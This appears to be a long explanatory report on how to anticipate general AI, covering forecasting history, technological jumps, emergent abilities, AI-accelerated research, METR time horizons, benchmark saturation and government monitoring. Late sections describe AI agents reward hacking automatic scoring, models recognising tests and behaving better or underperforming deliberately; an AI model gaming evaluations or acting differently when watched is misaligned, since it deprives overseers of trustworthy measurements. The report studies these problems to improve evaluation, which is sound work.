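Hofstadter had good reason to change his opinion of chess, because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could win without general intelligence. But calling a task decisive beforehand, dismissing it afterwards and never changing one's estimate would be evasion. Several weak signs together should raise the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sign is 1.5 times as probable if general AI is near as if it is not. Five independent signs would multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6, and move a sceptic from 5% to 29%. But of the five signs that machines have clearly reached, three (Winograd schemas, the Turing test and dialogue) were reached by language models, so they may not be independent. If those three count as one, the sceptic should move only to about 15%.

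The record supports part of the claim that general AI is harder than assumed. Experts repeatedly thought a task needed general intelligence, then saw a machine without such intelligence do it, which is consistent with Mitchell's first fallacy. But the record doesn't support the idea that progress on any particular task will be slow. Forecasters underestimated progress on both Go, which Hut thought might take a hundred years, and the Olympiad, where superforecasters gave the eventual result a 2.3% chance.

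Today's warning signs may not turn out like chess, which computers mastered without becoming generally intelligent. Deep Blue was built only to play chess, whereas a single current model can converse, write programs and solve unfamiliar puzzles. That breadth is better evidence of generality than any one score, even if some of it comes from targeted training.

The tests also last for less time than they used to. The first ARC-AGI puzzles lasted five years, and version 3 lasted under six months. If a government had decided in March 2026 to start preparing once a model matched people on version 3, it would have had to start by September.

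## Could general AI arrive without visible warning?

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose in several steps over six months, so anyone following it had some notice. General AI could arrive with less warning if progress jumps, or if the last advances happen inside a company that uses AI to speed up its own research.

### Inventors who didn't see it coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that breakthroughs often look decades away until shortly before they happen, even to the people who make them. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one in December 1942. Yudkowsky also thinks people wait for social permission before acting on a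 threat.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why experts may not see a breakthrough coming. First, researchers judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have, although much better tools may be only a few years away. Second, the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts know less than that team. Four years after the Wrights flew, some respected thinkers still called heavier-than-air flight impossible.

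These stories are memorable because the forecasts failed. Few people remember an inventor who said "fifty years" and was right, or one who promised a breakthrough that never came. Wilbur Wright told his story in a 1908 speech as a joke about his ability to predict. Fermi's estimate also left a 10% chance of success, and he kept doing the experiments. His colleague Leo Szilard took that chance so seriously that he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939. This was six years before Hiroshima, but the public never heard the warning.

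Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when a breakthrough really was fifty years away. He argues that experts say the same thing when it is near, so their doubts are not evidence either way. That is true only if experts are equally likely to express doubt in both situations (a likelihood ratio of one), and a few anecdotes can't establish that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts call a breakthrough distant 60% of the time when it is near and 90% of the time when it is far off. Hearing them say so would lower a person's estimate of the chance that it is near from 50% to 40%, so expert doubt would be weak evidence that it is far off.

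Experts may do better with narrower questions. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one said that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. A new method reached about 70% within months, but the forecast held. A score of 90.1% came in November 2019, after the two years had passed.

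### How often technologies jump

A less selective test is to count the jumps across many technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) examined 38 historical trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. It measured each jump by how many years early it came compared with the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

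The study called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly broke from the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb, caused all 14 of these jumps. On average, a trend had about one every thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

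AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. A LessWrong post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, estimated 8%. It found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that a third of those 12 would be confirmed by closer checking, leaving four in 50. One commenter thought even this might be too high.

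A jump in one record can be foreseeable from another. Grace explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that planes became faster for years after 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic, so ships remained the fastest way across. When a plane flew across non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles produced an even larger jump in crossing speed in 1957. A missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

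Sometimes a warning sign appears only shortly before a breakthrough. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that did this at about 30 kelvin, close to the limit that physicists thought theory allowed. The temperature was only a little above the earlier trend, but the kind of material was unexpected. A year later, a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, so a physicist who understood the first result had about a year to anticipate the second.

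AI Impacts examined only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years or more in either. This offers limited reassurance, because the image-recognition trend included AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom although it was less than ten years ahead of earlier results. People watching only the error rate could have missed the field's most important change in decades.

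Grace also noticed that jumps often mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI is likely to be followed by rapid progress.

General AI could still develop differently from bridges and telegraphs. In an earlier review, AI Impacts found the arguments for expecting a sudden jump in AI progress "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The historical record gives a starting estimate, which should be adjusted using evidence about AI itself.

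### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The best-known evidence for jumps in AI concerns the size of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They looked for a pattern, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), in which a model does no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, and then does much better. Wei, Tay and colleagues listed 137 such abilities and concluded that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, good tests of today's models might reveal little about what the next one can do.

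Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps on one large collection of tasks occurred under one of two scores that give no partial credit. When they scored arithmetic by how close an answer came, rather than by whether every digit was right, the sudden improvement became gradual.

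The reason is the accumulation of errors that LeCun described. A model that gets each step right with probability *s* completes *k* independent steps with probability *s<sup>k</sup>*. For a task of 20 steps:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the success rate on the whole task from about 1% to about 36%. On a test with 100 such tasks, a model with 0.70 accuracy per step would probably score zero, as would a much worse one. Researchers who recorded only completed tasks would see no progress for a long time and miss the steady improvement that scoring each step would show.

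Schaeffer's explanation makes some jumps predictable, but their effects can still be sudden. A burglar who can do 19 of the 20 things needed to open a safe gets nothing until he learns the last one. Similarly, an AI system that could do every part of AI research except one couldn't complete the research by itself until it learned that part.

Scoring does not explain every sudden jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists tasks on which performance jumped even when answers could earn partial credit, including French–English translation and writing words in the phonetic alphabet.

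Attempts to predict these abilities have had mixed success. In late 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that briefly training a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have it. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained copies of the same small model from different random starting points. Some copies learned the task and others didn't, and the odds changed gradually as scale increased. A developer who can afford to train only one large model might therefore see a sudden jump even though the average of many copies would have improved smoothly.

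Also in 2025, Nicholas Lourie and two colleagues reviewed published attempts to predict larger models' task scores from those of smaller models. Scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

Scores that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), are easier to extrapolate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ECI has risen by nearly the same amount each time training computation has multiplied by a given factor. But a smooth average can hide a jump in a single ability, such as the ability to do AI research, which may be the most important one for early warning.

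### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems become very good at programming, take over parts of AI research and eventually run whole projects. The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that.

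Some people expected general AI to arrive gradually. One company researcher compared automation to adding workers and saw no sharp line between today's tools and automated research. If he is right, warning signs should build up over years.

Others expected rapid change once AI crossed a threshold. One suggested that once a model can reliably judge its own answers, progress will no longer have to wait for people to check them. Outsiders might then see a few years of useful programming tools followed by a few months of sweeping change.

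Many of the researchers interviewed pointed to bottlenecks. Computing power came up as a limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished carrying out experiments from coming up with good ideas for them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck can make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that cost 50 each, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's cost by 90% lowers the total from 100 to 55, while cutting it by 99% lowers the total only to 50.5. The total never falls below 50, however good AI becomes at the process it can improve.

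Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Company staff have seen unpublished results, but they also work for firms that need to impress investors. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for work on self-improving AI, so their counts can't show how common each view is in the field.

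### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback could keep accelerating progress by itself, without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Good assumed that it would, but ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Companies have needed more and more research effort to keep improving their algorithms at the same rate. Both research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability) have roughly tripled each year. On that record, each doubling of efficiency must bring a doubling of research effort, or progress will slow.
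2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
3. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points makes AI useful enough to double research effort. That requires an increase of about 15% for each point.

They then estimate the actual increase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. At that rate, doubling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5, and the acceleration would fade.

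The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research depends on computing power as well as labour. Both points suggest the true return is below 9%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the return seems to be rising. If, hypothetically, each of the first eight points raised productivity by 5% and each of the last eight by 13%, productivity would still have roughly quadrupled and the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would be close to the threshold.

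Progress can also be fast below the threshold, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people. The calculation leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more of both. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called their estimates "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Faster AI research would then wrongly suggest that general AI was near. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, which could quickly spread the gains to other kinds of work.

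### What outsiders would see

The feedback could pass the threshold before anyone noticed a change in the rate of progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that boost that remains after the whole development process, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above one, a small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. If *R* is 1.2 and each generation takes six months, the extra gain grows by at most 20% per generation, or 44% a year, and at first it could look like ordinary progress. Rapid progress doesn't prove *R* is above one, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips.

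Measuring one company at a time might not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains 0.5 from the other's published ideas and tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. Burtsev's model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured these quantities well enough to calculate the reproduction number of any real company.

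Outsiders would have even less information if companies kept their best research systems to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected this and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for secrecy, 17 of 25. The researchers who expected secrecy mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of chips, since a chip that serves customers can't also run experiments. Those who expected release mostly cited financial pressure, because companies that need billions from investors have to show them products and revenue.

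Secrecy can itself be a sign that important work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But he could not tell from this how far they had got.

Even a short delay before release could hide a lot of progress. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. If AI made research four times as fast, a six-month delay would hide as much progress as previously took two years.

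## What do present benchmarks measure, and when do they mislead?

People outside an AI company can rarely test its unreleased models, so most public evidence about how close general AI is comes from released models' benchmark scores. A single score is hard to interpret, since 80% on an easy test may reflect less ability than 10% on a hard one. Researchers have dealt with this by measuring tasks by how long they take people, combining many benchmarks on one scale, and scoring separate abilities side by side.

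### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

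The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR recorded over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Researchers fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>), where *h* and *β* are the numbers that fit that system's results best.
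4. They read off the 50% point. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The number *β* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the system has a one-in-three chance of completing a two-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

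A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, not to how long the system can work unattended. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The system's success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

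GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, GPT-4 one of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour in February 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for later models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
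| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon barely changed, so someone who needs reliable work would have seen almost no progress.

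Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, but the estimated size of the speedup depends on the choice of tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 89 for the enlarged one. The enlarged suite also raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed.

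### Where the tasks run out

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model solves most of the suite, the task length at which it is measured to succeed half the time depends on a few long tasks whose lengths are partly guesses. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

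The results have also become more sensitive to statistical modelling. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, while the estimates for earlier models changed less.

METR published new measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people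 at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A trend in time horizons can be turned into an estimate of lead time. Suppose a government wants to be ready before AI systems can complete projects that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. If the best system has a horizon of 16 hours, the time left is

log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 16) × doubling time,

or about 3.4 doublings.

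| Doubling time | Time left, starting from 16 hours | If the true starting value is 2.3 times higher or lower | Time left at 80% success, starting from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 to 13 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 9 to 18 months | 22 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 14 to 30 months | 35 months |

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that a one-month horizon would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Counting from spring 2026, even the slowest trend in the table puts it in early 2028. The last column starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which Naam puts at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A government concerned only with reliable systems would have six months to a year longer.

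The starting value is the weakest part of the calculation. METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, so the true figure could be well above that. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is a range of 3.5 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, so if only the fastest workers finish a hard task, its recorded length will be too short. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, the range used in the table. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks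 equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger workers on the harder tasks, which could change the slope as well.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, leaves out every model above 16 hours and extends a line fitted to the others. This avoids relying on one unreliable value, but the study's error bands reflect only which models it includes, not whether METR chose representative tasks.

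The trend may also fail to hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems would reach the one-month horizon sooner if difficulty also rose little between 16 and 167 hours, and later if it rose steeply. Nobody can tell which to expect without testing tasks of that length.

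Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from which tasks it solved. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at programming tasks, even where the hours it shows shouldn't be taken literally.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form, it assumes that a model with ability *C* will score

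1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once.

For example, suppose one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a second model has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. If *a* is 1 for both benchmarks, the first model's scores put the hard benchmark 3.6 units above the easy one. The second model's ability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, so it should score about 97% on the easy benchmark. With enough overlaps of this kind, we can place GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on the same scale.

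The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is based on how long tasks take humans, but that the ECI can draw on many more benchmarks because it doesn't need those times.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch has estimated that the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, which would mean the horizon doubles roughly every 4.3 months. That is close to recent estimates of METR's trend, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

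Companies calculate their own versions of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report, says OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

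An index can show an acceleration but not its cause. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. If most of them test mathematics and programming, a model that improves only at those will seem to have improved in general.

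### Profiles of separate abilities

An ability profile avoids this problem by keeping the scores apart. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors based their ten domains, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), on a long-established theory of human intelligence. Each domain is worth ten points, and GPT-5's total of 57 breaks down as follows:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
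| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Hendrycks and co-authors add the domain scores together, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in every domain except memory storage would score 90%, yet it couldn't learn on the job. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 zero, despite everything it can do. The separate domain scores are more informative than either combined score, because anyone who thinks a particular ability is essential can track its score.

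Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, compares AI systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The framework rates generality separately, so the chess program Stockfish can be superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "emerging", the lowest level of general AI, which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. They did not specify a set of tests, so two people applying the framework to the same model could disagree about its level.

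In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published nine scales for rating AI, each running from level 1 to level 5, which represents full human ability. Its experts rated the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and at level 2 for problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking, handling objects, and robotics. Because the scales include physical and social skills, they are useful to governments planning for changes in work. But expert committees take time to produce ratings. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, so two-year-old ratings may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses.

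### Benchmarks that wear out

Profiles and indices depend on the underlying tests. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the tests to distinguish them.

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 44%, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Later models had little room to score higher, so anyone following only MMLU would have seen progress almost stop just as AI agents were learning to do hours of programming work.

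Making the questions much harder did not make a benchmark last longer. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated. The test showed a very rapid advance in mathematics, but it can no longer show whether the next model is better.

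Faulty questions can make saturation hard to recognise. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of the whole set had errors. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore be marked wrong on some of them, so scores may level off at about 93% even when models have no real room to improve. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

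In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. These faulty tests made AI systems look less capable than they were.

Faults in a benchmark can also make a system look better than it is. An AI agent may pass the automatic scoring without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review those runs before it publishes a result. When it revised its task suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks that were too easy to cheat on.

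Contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training, also inflates scores. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the answers and can work out half of the rest. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, although its real ability is 50%. If the next version has memorised two-fifths, its score will rise to 70% without any gain in ability.

OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified problems and their solutions. On problems with faulty tests, a model that reproduces the original fix from its training data may pass while one that writes its own correct solution fails.

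One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, which showed that contamination was real. The leading models did about as well as before, so contamination didn't explain their results. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month, questions generated at the time of testing, and private question sets under strict access controls. Each makes memorising less useful, although a changing test makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

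### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

A test with no errors and no leaks can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving exam with only written questions might be fair and accurate but would have low construct validity as a test of driving.

In 2025 a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so many reported differences could have been due to chance. About half of the benchmarks claimed to measure something such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear and agreed definition. The reviewers also noted that designers often reuse convenient material, such as questions from exams taken without a calculator. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model could do well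 on them and still fail when the numbers are larger.

Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist of five questions for time horizons: whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, whether human time means the same thing in every task, whether human time predicts an AI system's success, and whether equal steps in time are equally hard. For METR's programming tasks, human time predicts success well, except in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

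Time horizons seem less useful for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that how long a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A system might complete a programming task that takes a person a week but fail at a scheduling problem that takes ten minutes. No single horizon would then describe how close the system was to general AI. METR expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or more across all economically valuable work.

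The name "time horizon" may suggest more than the tests support, like the names in AI programs that McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

### Test scores and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the best evidence about unselected work, because it covers tasks that the company's researchers actually gave to AI agents. From March to October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

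A rough calculation from these figures shows why people disagree about how fast AI is improving at real work. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It doubles every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tests. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to determine a curve with any confidence, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

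Naam, who had more detailed data, also found that the time horizon at 80% success grew slowly. He estimates that horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer. He concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by the hours its testers need, and those testers are skilled but new to each task, whereas a company's own engineers know their code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's software. If the same range applied at OpenAI, a gap of only about two to seven times would remain unexplained.

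Messier work probably explains some of the rest. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness on 16 features, such as whether the situation changes while the worker is acting and whether a resource can run out. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR has also found that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. Code can pass its tests but lack the documentation or structure a colleague would need before using it.

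A benchmark could still be a useful warning even if AI does better on it than on real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work followed the same trend, doubling every four months, it would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. But if reliability grows as slowly as Naam's figures suggest, the delay could be much longer, and a government that prepared on the benchmark's schedule might think it had responded to a false alarm.

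### When a model recognises the test

All these measurements rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use and sometimes behave differently in tests. Test results may therefore not predict how a model will behave in real use.

A safety test will give too reassuring a result if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. If a model does worse than it could on a test of ability, its score is only a lower bound on its ability, and an early-warning indicator based on that score may fail to trigger when it should. Harder questions would not solve this, so evaluators also need evidence from ordinary use, most of which the developers hold.

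## What must developers disclose for outsiders to see general AI coming?

In 2021 governments had no regular way of finding out what AI systems could do, and mostly consulted experts after something had surprised them. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they do inflation and traffic. Officials and contractors would test products on the market, follow benchmark scores and research papers, and track which companies had the skilled people, data and computing power. One purpose was early warning. Language models were improving predictably as developers trained them with more computation, so a government that knew where the largest computations were running could tell which companies would probably have the most capable systems next.

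Much of this now exists. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, the European Commission's AI Office receives reports on them, and Epoch AI tracks computing power from public sources. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments didn't measure AI, companies would pay for measurement that suited their interests. That has partly come true. The main figures on how much AI research is done by AI systems come from the companies that build them, including Anthropic, which Clark co-founded.

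In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should look only at what an ordinary customer could see. That rule would now exclude the best evidence of how close general AI is.

### What public tests leave out

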